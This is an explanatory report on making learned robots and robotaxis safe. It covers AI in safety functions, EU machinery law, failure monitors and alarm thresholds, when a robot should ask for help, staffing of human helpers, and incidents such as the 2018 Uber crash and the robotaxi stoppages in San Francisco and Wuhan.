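The chip maker NVIDIA takes the opposite view. It sells Halos for Robotics, a package of computers and safety software, and argues that traditional protection is inadequate once robots leave their cages for less structured spaces. Stopping at every obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot", NVIDIA's Amit Goel says in Quartz. The article explains that a robot that freezes whenever somebody comes near cannot pass tools or share a load. Preferred Robotics takes a middle course with its Kachaka robot, which uses AI to help find obstacles but conventional software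 to control its movement, according to Stacker.

NVIDIA's design for loading lorry trailers is a good test of both views. Inside a trailer, an autonomous forklift's sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. NVIDIA places cameras around the loading dock and uses AI to track people and the forklift. When the forklift is in the trailer and the loading area is empty, a small decision program mutes (temporarily switches off) the forklift's own protection. The program restores it as soon as a worker enters the area, or when a monitor detects a blocked camera, a lost connection or unfamiliar conditions such as dim light.

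This design partly answers Vecna's objection. The decision program follows fixed rules on a processor isolated from the AI, and a camera fault restores the conventional protection. But while that protection is off, a worker's safety depends on the AI detecting her. If it fails to detect her behind a pallet, the decision program follows its rules correctly and leaves the protection off. The monitor may not help, because the camera image has no fault. NVIDIA's software also discards reports that arrive too late. Discarding a late report that a worker has entered is dangerous unless the delay itself restores the protection.

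Suppose, for illustration, that one worker an hour enters the loading area while the protection is off. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the AI may overlook at most one worker in a million. If it overlooked one in 10,000, its dangerous failure rate would be 100 times the limit.

No published miss rate shows whether the trailer design detects reliably enough. NVIDIA reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected the design as a "safety concept", but a sound concept can still have a poor detection rate. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still assessing whether the underlying computer and software were ready for certification, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*.

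A deployer can let AI add protection much more readily than remove it. In the example warehouse, ceiling cameras could slow a robot before a blind corner. If they missed somebody, the robot's own protection would still be on. The cameras should be allowed to switch that protection off only if they are at least as reliable as it is.

This rule is harder to apply to humanoids that work without barriers, because a robot that has to sit down for people but not for racks must tell them apart. Agility Robotics is building NVIDIA's computer and software into Digit's system for detecting people. It plans to have NVIDIA's inspection laboratory check the robot before an independent body certifies it. Until such a system has a proven detection rate, a barrier is the safer choice.

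### Standards and European law

No international standard yet sets requirements for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, describes methods for using AI inside a safety function, putting conventional safety functions around AI, and using AI to design safety functions.

Its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three uses and is meant to be read alongside the existing safety standards, according to ISO/IEC. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Manufacturers cannot yet claim to meet the specification, though they can prepare for it.

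European law will change sooner, on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, begins to apply. It will require an independent body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" (European Parliament, *Regulation on machinery products*). It isn't obvious whether this covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) thinks it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. A manufacturer could argue the opposite, but would be wise to plan for the assessment.

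The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of their safety functions. A network that only chooses which tote to pick up does not need the independent assessment. Keeping AI out may be harder for makers of two-legged robots. Stacker describes a trained layer of Digit's software that keeps the robot steady when something bumps or pushes it. If a robot needs such software to stop without falling, the software is arguably part of the safety function.

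The regulation requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and space, and its safety software to keep a record of its decisions for a year, regardless of who assesses the robot. Autonomous mobile machines must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk. A power failure must not create a hazard, and a robot that falls over without power cannot strictly meet that requirement. However, if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible, and the regulation does not specify how close that is for a humanoid.

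In July 2026, the EU moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery out of its general AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under two laws. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable standards adopted under the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised AI standards of its own. A company that sells a robot with an AI safety function in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the general safety requirements and persuade an independent assessor that it has done so.

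## Detecting trouble and deciding when to ask for help

Safety functions protect people from a robot, but they do nothing about a robot that has picked up the wrong tote or is losing its grip on one. To detect such mistakes, engineers add a monitor, a program that checks the robot while it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The robot can then stop, correct itself or ask a person for help. These monitors have no performance level, so a deployer should use them in addition to safety functions, not instead of them.

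### How monitors detect trouble

A learned controller gives no error message when it is about to fail, so monitors have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between the controller's own plans. Many controllers turn random numbers into a short plan of movement, so the same camera image can lead to different plans. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the controller make two plans from the same image at every decision. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the robot makes one small movement towards a position from a successful demonstration, and then the controller carries on. The threshold is set so that only 5% of decisions on the training data exceed it. In 10,030 simulated tasks, this method raised the success rate of a controller called QwenPI from 80.2% to 84.6%. On a real arm, its average score over four tasks rose from 67% to 79%.

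A controller can also be consistently wrong. If it mistakes a grey box for a grey tote, both plans will lead to the box. Chen and colleagues report that mistakes about positions or instructions may not set off the alarm for this reason. With QwenPI, the alarm went off in 78–100% of failed runs, depending on what the test had disturbed, and in 9–43% of successful ones. With another controller, SmolVLA, it went off in only 24% of failed runs. Consistent mistakes may explain some of the failures the alarm missed.

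Other monitors compare successive plans. One controller in *FailureSpot* (2026) plans 50 movements ahead but replans after five, so each plan largely overlaps with the next. If the robot plans to take a tote by its left side and a moment later by its right, it is probably in trouble. This comparison, too, can miss a mistake that the robot repeats from one plan to the next. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares several detectors, including one that measures how far the overlapping parts of successive plans diverge. Its own detector combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. This catches more failures but also produces the false alarms of both signals.

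A monitor can also check whether the camera image resembles anything in the training data. This should help with dim light or a new type of tote, but robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes and fail in familiar ones. When Chen and colleagues tested this check, it raised an alarm in 15–29% of failed runs and 6–18% of successful ones. In tests with altered instructions, it flagged successful runs more often than failed ones.

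Trained failure predictors learn from recorded runs labelled as successes or failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on one such predictor, SAFE, which reads the controller's internal signals and estimates at every moment whether the run will fail. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similar monitor that caught 99% of failures in one test, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. But half of its alarms came 10 or more steps after the failure had begun, which may be soon enough for a slipping tote but not for a hand in the gripper. The monitor scored 0.58 on the opening frames of another controller's runs, where guessing would score 0.5.

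Such predictors can become outdated when the robot gets a new task or new software. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. In replays of recorded robot runs, the monitor ranked failures better than a fixed one after an unannounced change, but not before it. It also needs feedback after every run on whether the robot succeeded, which may be late or missing in a busy warehouse.

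Finally, a second AI model can use the camera images to judge whether the robot is making progress. Because this model interprets the instruction independently, it may detect that the robot is carrying the wrong box even when the robot is moving normally.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing it so that the monitor misses no more than a stated share of failures. Suppose an engineer has the monitor's danger scores from *N* past failures. If the next failure is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking. With the threshold at the lowest of the *N* scores, the monitor misses the next failure only if it scores lower still, which has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). With the threshold at the *k*th lowest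 score, the miss rate is

*k* / (*N* + 1).

Nineteen recorded failures are therefore enough for a miss rate of 5%, however the scores are distributed.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to a program that predicts whether a gripper will pick up an object. When they set the limit on the miss rate to 5%, the monitor missed 5% of the failed grasps and wrongly flagged 11% of the good ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and wrongly flagged 4%. When they replaced the program's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the monitor flagged 90–95% of good grasps. A guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful, and a buyer also needs to know the false-alarm rate.

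The method assumes that past and future failures are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. A new floor, a new gripper or an update to the controller can break this assumption. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the miss rate is also only an average over many possible sets of recorded failures. An engineer who uses the lowest of 19 scores has a roughly one-in-seven chance (0.9¹⁹) of setting a threshold that misses more than 10% of failures. Misses may also occur together. Luo and colleagues warn that the guarantee is less reassuring for the owner of a large fleet than for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one such failure.

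For irreversible failures, the main obstacle is the number of examples needed. A miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 recorded failures, and nobody will collect that many cases of an injury such as a crushed hand. Simulated failures count only if they are exchangeable with real ones.

Many robot monitors base the calculation on successful runs instead, because these are plentiful. The method in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), for example, guarantees that a successful run will stay below the alarm threshold with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a buyer who reads "95% guaranteed" needs to find out which of the two the figure refers to.

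### When asking for help is worth the cost

Help takes up a person's time and holds up the robot. Suppose that the robot will make a mistake with probability *p*, that the mistake would cost *L*, and that help costs *h* and always prevents the mistake. Acting alone then costs *pL* on average and asking costs *h*, so the robot should ask when

*pL* > *h*, or *p* > *h*/*L*.

If help in the example warehouse costs $1.50 (an invented price), a robot that might destroy $40 worth of goods should ask when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1.50/40, or 3.75%. If it might cause a $20,000 loss, the threshold is 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000.

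People sometimes give wrong answers, however. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, derive a rule that allows for this. Their simulated helper gives a wrong answer with probability *w* = 5% and a useless one with probability *u* = 15%, after which the robot relies on its own judgement. In the notation above, the robot should ask when

*p* > (*h*/*L* + *w*) / (1 − *u*).

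In their simulation, a question carries a penalty of 3 units and a wrong repair a penalty of 10, so the threshold for asking rises from 30% to 41%. The effect is much larger for expensive mistakes. With the same helper, the threshold for the $20,000 loss rises from 0.0075% to 5.9%, because a robot that is right 99% of the time gains little by asking someone who is wrong one time in 20. For expensive decisions, the deployer therefore needs a very reliable helper, a second person to check the answer, or a robot that does not act when in doubt.

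To apply the rule, the robot also needs the value of *p*. Pathak and Krishna showed simulated failures to six open AI models that interpret images and text, and asked for the cause of each. The models' stated confidence was uninformative. One put it at 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, while another put it at 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The models' decisions to ask for help also did not take account of the penalty for asking. Three of them asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 10. The tests covered only 35 or 36 failures of each type, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on how often the model has been right in tests, not on its stated confidence.

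Sometimes the robot can consult another sensor instead of a person. In a simulation, a simple program using force measurements identified in 99% of cases why an object had slipped from the gripper, but no program using camera images exceeded 55%. The simulation favours the force sensor because the simulated images do not show weight or friction, but checking the gripper's own readings first takes almost no effort.

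Help can also be useless if it comes at the wrong moment or from someone inexperienced. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used 134 simulated missions to train an exploring robot to estimate how far it would get alone and how much a person's advice would add. Compared with a fixed rule that called for help if, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, the trained robot explored more efficiently, sent fewer unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without holding back experts. It could learn this because every request produced a measurable result, the area explored afterwards. Irreversible failures are too rare for a robot to learn from them in the same way.

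### Why irreversible actions need fixed rules

A deployer could test whether a robot can recognise a 0.0075% chance of a $20,000 loss by letting it act 40,000 times when it estimates that level of risk. If the estimates are right, about three actions will go wrong, at a cost of about $60,000. Three errors are too few to tell whether the true rate is half or twice the estimate, and the goods, lighting or software may well have changed before the test ends.

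Fixed rules that involve no estimate are safer for irreversible actions. In the example warehouse, robots could need a person's approval before moving any tote whose barcode marks it as insulin or irreplaceable goods. If one tote in 1,000 carries such a mark (an invented share), the robots ask 20,000 times a year, at a cost of $30,000. The rule pays for itself if it prevents two $20,000 losses a year. It works however confident the robot is, but only if somebody has labelled the tote correctly.

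If a person could be hurt, the deployer should not let the cost of help determine whether the robot asks for it. For example, a robotaxi that may have someone underneath it should wait for a person to check. Other dangers, such as a gripper closing on a hand, leave no time to ask.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if the robot seldom makes mistakes. Suppose that a monitor in the example warehouse catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good tasks (both figures invented). The 50 robots move 5,000 totes an hour and get 0.5% of them wrong:

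| | Tasks an hour | Share flagged | Alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 25 | 90% | 22.5 |
| Good tasks | 4,975 | 5% | 248.75 |
| Total | 5,000 | | about 271 |

Only 22.5 of the 271 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.45% of good tasks. A monitor with the 99% detection rate and 3% false alarm rate from the test of internal signals would still raise 174 alarms an hour, of which 14% would be correct.

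There is an alarm every 13 seconds, so answering them all would take a sizeable staff and, at $1.50 each, cost about $1.6 million a year, although the errors themselves cost only $190,000. An average error costs $1.90, so by the rule for asking, a call for help is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 79%. At 8%, it is cheaper to let the robot drop the occasional tote. But if an error would certainly destroy $40 worth of goods, 8% is well above the 3.75% threshold. The deployer should therefore send people only the alarms that concern fragile or valuable totes, and let the robots handle the rest.

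### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Even a correct alarm is useless if nothing can still be done, and a false alarm can spoil a task that was going well. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in simulation. They saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps while two learned controllers moved objects with a robot arm. From the saved states, they then tried two responses. In one, the controller carried on. In the other, the arm paused, usually let go of anything it held and backed away before the controller resumed. They ran 128,340 of these continuations.

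The team calls a state recoverable if at least one available response has an estimated chance of 50% or more of completing the task in the time left. Recoverability therefore depends on which responses the robot has, just as the safe-stoppable envelope depends on the stopping routine. With a controller called OpenVLA-OFT, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a recoverable state if the controller could only carry on, and 34 did if the scripted retreat was also available. But the retreat sometimes made matters worse. When the team deliberately weakened the controller, 50 of 51 failed runs were recoverable at some point by carrying on and only 43 by retreating.

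The team then asked whether it pays to stop the robot at every alarm and start the task again. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor detects, *S* the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and *C* the cost of interrupting a good one. Acting on the alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate *f* satisfies

*f* < (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*dS* / *C*).

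Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of good runs. A real monitor that checked for lack of progress detected 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Intervening that late saved little time, so its limit was only 1.0%. The team had set it for a false alarm rate of 5%, and its rate in the test was 7.25%. Another monitor, also set for 5%, had a rate of 26.5% on new tasks. With the two controllers at full strength, the team could not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. One monitor was slightly better with the weakened controller, which failed in about a third of its runs.

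Deployers should not conclude that they can ignore alarms, because all 262 failures in the experiment were timeouts, so ignoring an alarm lost only time. The permissible false-alarm rate rises in proportion to *S*. If each correct alarm saved 100 times as much, the permissible rate would rise from 1.0% to 100%, and acting on every alarm would be worthwhile. A less disruptive response also helps. Using the scripted retreat instead of a restart cut the overhead of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. *RESETTLE*'s single corrective movement interrupts the robot even less, which may be why that method improves results despite its many false alarms.

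The experiment also casts doubt on some high monitor scores. Failed runs always lasted the full 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could separate them perfectly from successful ones. When the team scored the progress monitor only on the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A buyer should ask how well a monitor performs while there is still time to act.

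### A second AI model as supervisor

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervises a learned controller, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in simulated kitchens. The controller starts with the whole task. About every eight seconds of simulated motion, Astra judges from camera images whether the robot has made progress on the current step. If it has not, Astra rewords the instruction, for example by describing the peeler the robot should pick up. If the robot then fails physically twice at the same step, Astra may briefly move the arm itself.

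The team ran the same 200 scenes with the robot alone, with Astra, and with a control program that only repeated the original instruction at regular intervals:

| | Scenes solved, of 200 | Of the 115 the robot solved alone | Of the 85 it failed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Instruction repeated, no supervisor | 113 | 96 | 17 |
| Supervised by Astra | 141 | 104 | 37 |

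Astra appears to have rescued 37 scenes and spoiled 11. But the control program gained 17 scenes and lost 19 without any supervision, so a scene's outcome can evidently change from one run to the next. The control program also failed in all 11 scenes that Astra lost, so the comparison does not prove that Astra spoiled them. The control program solved 15 of the 37 rescued scenes, which leaves 22 as stronger evidence that supervision helped. Astra probably did some harm, since it intervened in all 11 lost scenes. In three of them, its corrective grasp missed and the software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again.

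The better the robot, the less harm a supervisor can afford to do. If the robot alone succeeds at a rate *b* and the supervisor rescues a share *s* of its failures, the supervisor must preserve at least

1 − *s*(1 − *b*)/*b*

of its successes to break even. In the experiment, this came to 68%, and Astra preserved 90%. The robots in the example warehouse already succeed at 99.5% of their tasks. A supervisor that rescued the same share of their failures would have to preserve 99.8% of their successes, so it could spoil only about one good task in 460. At the loss rate in the experiment, it would spoil one in ten.

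Astra is also slow, and waiting for its replies took up 87% of the running time. A falling robot would hit the floor long before the next eight-second check, so this kind of supervisor cannot prevent a fall, though it may save a task.

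## Staffing and designing the human fallback

When a robot signals for help, someone has to respond in time and be able to do something useful. Whether that happens depends on the kind of help the deployer has chosen and how many people are on duty.

### Four kinds of help

A worker beside the robot can press a stop button. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path, and the robot carries out the advice itself. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the distant person controls the robot's movements directly. A standby supervisor, such as the test driver of an experimental car, watches the machine work by itself and must take over as soon as it makes a mistake.

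| Kind of help | Who is in control | How fast it works | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with a stop button | The robot, until the worker stops it | A second or two if the worker is watching, plus the stopping time | Further harm from a robot that is moving wrongly | A fall, or a danger the worker does not notice |
| Remote assistance | The robot, which may reject the advice | Seconds to minutes | Long stoppages and bad choices in unusual scenes | Anything that happens before the answer arrives |
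| Remote driving | The distant person | Seconds to minutes to connect, then a short delay on every command | A robot staying stuck in a dangerous place | A sudden collision, or harm after the connection fails |
| Standby supervisor | The machine, until the supervisor takes over | About 3 seconds on average, but far longer for some people | Mistakes that develop slowly | Sudden mistakes, or any mistake during a lapse of attention |

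Delays matter most in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers 4 metres in that time. Remote assistance tolerates longer delays because the robot keeps checking its surroundings and can ignore outdated advice.

Since help may come late or not at all, the robot has to be safe while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, makes it a safety requirement that a lorry can reach safety by itself if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. A robot in the example warehouse should put down its tote and leave the aisle before it asks for help. If the wait is long, it should kneel and cut its power. A deployer can test this by telling the helpers to ignore a request and checking whether anyone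 is in more danger as a result.

### Why people are poor at standing by

A standby supervisor may be unable to take over when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that were too hard to automate. An operator who seldom does the job by hand loses the skill, yet needs it when conditions are abnormal. And if the machine decides faster than she can, she cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that need a person least often may require the most spending on training.

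She also drew on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's research in the 1940s into why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

Drivers need time to take over, even after a clear alarm. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Study averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no urgency, or up to 29 if they had been reading. Merat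 and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Urgency explains part of the difference between these results, so the longest times do not show how people react in an emergency. But most simulator volunteers know that something is going to happen, while a supervisor on an ordinary shift may have gone months without an incident. A designer who relies on a takeover should plan for the slowest people rather than the average.

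### The death in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

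The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response so the car wouldn't brake for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during the pause. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

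An alarm at the first detection could have given the operator enough time to stop. At 19 metres per second (43 mph), an operator who took 2.7 seconds to react would have had about 55 metres left, and hard braking would have stopped the car in less than 30. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact was too late for anyone to react. The Board also found that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time without an alarm.

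The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, like Vasquez, takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

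Test cars still depend on standby supervisors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accepts a test driver who monitors the car and is "capable of taking over immediate physical control". Research on attention suggests that few people can do this for a whole shift unless they monitor in short turns, work with a second person or have a camera that detects when they look away.

Robotaxi companies avoid the problem by having remote staff respond to requests instead of watching the cars. Nobody has to stay alert for hours in case something happens, but the helper knows nothing about the scene when a request arrives. This also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, which the Uber car did too late.

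### How many helpers a warehouse needs

In our invented example warehouse, the robots make 25 requests for help an hour, the same as the number of task errors they would otherwise make. Each request takes a helper 3 minutes, so the work keeps an average of 25 × 3/60 = 1.25 people busy. One helper can finish only 20 requests an hour and falls further behind all day. Two helpers can keep up on average, but some robots have to wait when requests come in clusters.

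The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how long such queues become when he studied telephone exchanges. His formula, known as Erlang C, assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average *s*, and that nobody gives up waiting. If *c* helpers share work that would keep *a* people busy, the probability that a request has to wait is

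*P* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

The mean wait over all requests is *Ps*/(*c* − *a*). With two helpers, *B* is 2.08 and *P* is 2.08/(1 + 1.25 + 2.08) = 48%, so the mean wait is 0.48 × 3/0.75 = 1.9 minutes.

| Helpers | Requests that wait | Mean wait, all requests | Requests that wait over 5 minutes | Time each helper is busy |
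|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 1.9 minutes | 14% | 63% |
| 3 | 16% | 16 seconds | 0.8% | 42% |
| 4 | 4% | 3 seconds | 0.04% | 31% |

The third helper cuts the robots' combined waiting time by about 41 minutes an hour, enough to move 69 more totes. The price of $1.50 per request implies a wage of $30 an hour, so each extra tote costs about 43 cents. The $1.50 covers only the three minutes of work on each request. With three helpers on duty, the warehouse also pays for the time they spend waiting, so 25 requests an hour cost $90, or $3.60 each.

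All this assumes that the robots ask for help only when they need it. If the monitor whose alarms are mostly false passed all 271 alarms an hour to people, the warehouse would need at least 14 helpers to keep up.

Erlang's formula also fails when the requests have a common cause. Suppose a lighting failure makes all 50 robots request help at once. At three minutes per request, three helpers need about 50 minutes to finish, and the average robot waits about 24 minutes. To finish in nine minutes, the warehouse would need 17 helpers, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

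### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis asked for human help faster than staff could answer. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it may go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and those waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

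*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a March 2026 public hearing by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), gives a fuller account of the damage. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews removed at least two of the cars. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That would be about half the national fleet that Waymo reported two months later, so the figure may count stops instead of cars.

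Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 70 remote staff take 30 seconds over each request (an invented figure), so they can answer 140 a minute. If a power cut raises requests to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After half an hour it contains 1,800 requests, and a car that asks for help at that point waits about 13 minutes. In practice fewer staff would be available, because Waymo assigns each request only to staff with the right training.

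Stopped cars can also create more requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if each helper handles one car at a time and does not see the rest of the queue.

Each stopped car was arguably in a safe state by itself, since it was not going to hit anyone, but a street full of them was not safe for the patient waiting for the ambulance. A deployer therefore has to check that the fallback state is safe for the whole fleet as well as for one machine. In a warehouse, for instance, 50 kneeling robots must not block the fire exits.

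Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because a rule in the software made the cars request human checks. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Reducing requests this way is cheaper than keeping many helpers in reserve. But it also removes some human checks, and Waymo does not say in its account how often those checks had corrected a car.

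At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had also trained more of its emergency hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case, and asked for better emergency planning. Waymo's representatives declined to tell them how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles each remote worker covered or when the company would have more capacity. Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate remote operation.

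A warehouse can prepare in similar ways. If all 50 robots send the same question, one helper could answer it for all of them in 3 minutes, although a wrong answer would also reach all 50. The deployer can also run fewer robots when helpers are busy. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

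### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026). Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police suspected a system failure. Nobody reported an injury, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

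The help line failed too. A passenger named Lu was stranded for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road with lorries speeding past. His video shows the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. An overloaded line or the original fault could explain this. A deployer should make sure the help line does not depend on the system whose failure makes people call it.

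China responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles such as robotaxis and ordering local governments to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension also affected competitors such as Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A mass stoppage can therefore harm a whole industry far more than the lost trips do.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports no injuries, but some cars lost power and needed towing. According to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, their batteries ran down while they idled in the jam. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery. Waiting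 for help uses energy, so a robot needs to keep enough in reserve for its last safe movement and make that movement before the reserve runs out, even if no one has responded. The deployer also needs people nearby who can retrieve a stranded robot.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. The companies' letters and later answers to his office are the most detailed public account of that staff so far.

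| Company | Where the remote staff are | Can they move the vehicle themselves? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Only a short way at 2 mph, to clear a lane on a fast road | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | Up to 333 |
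| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |

Waymo wrote in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a car only when it is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla argues that direct control lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it, which is the kind of help San Francisco needed in December. It also allows a distant person, or an intruder in the system, to drive the car.

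Only Waymo's letter gives a staffing figure. About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo treats this ratio as confidential, although its letter contains both figures. Some of the cars will be parked or charging, so each worker serves fewer than 43 active ones. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that a remote worker is on duty.

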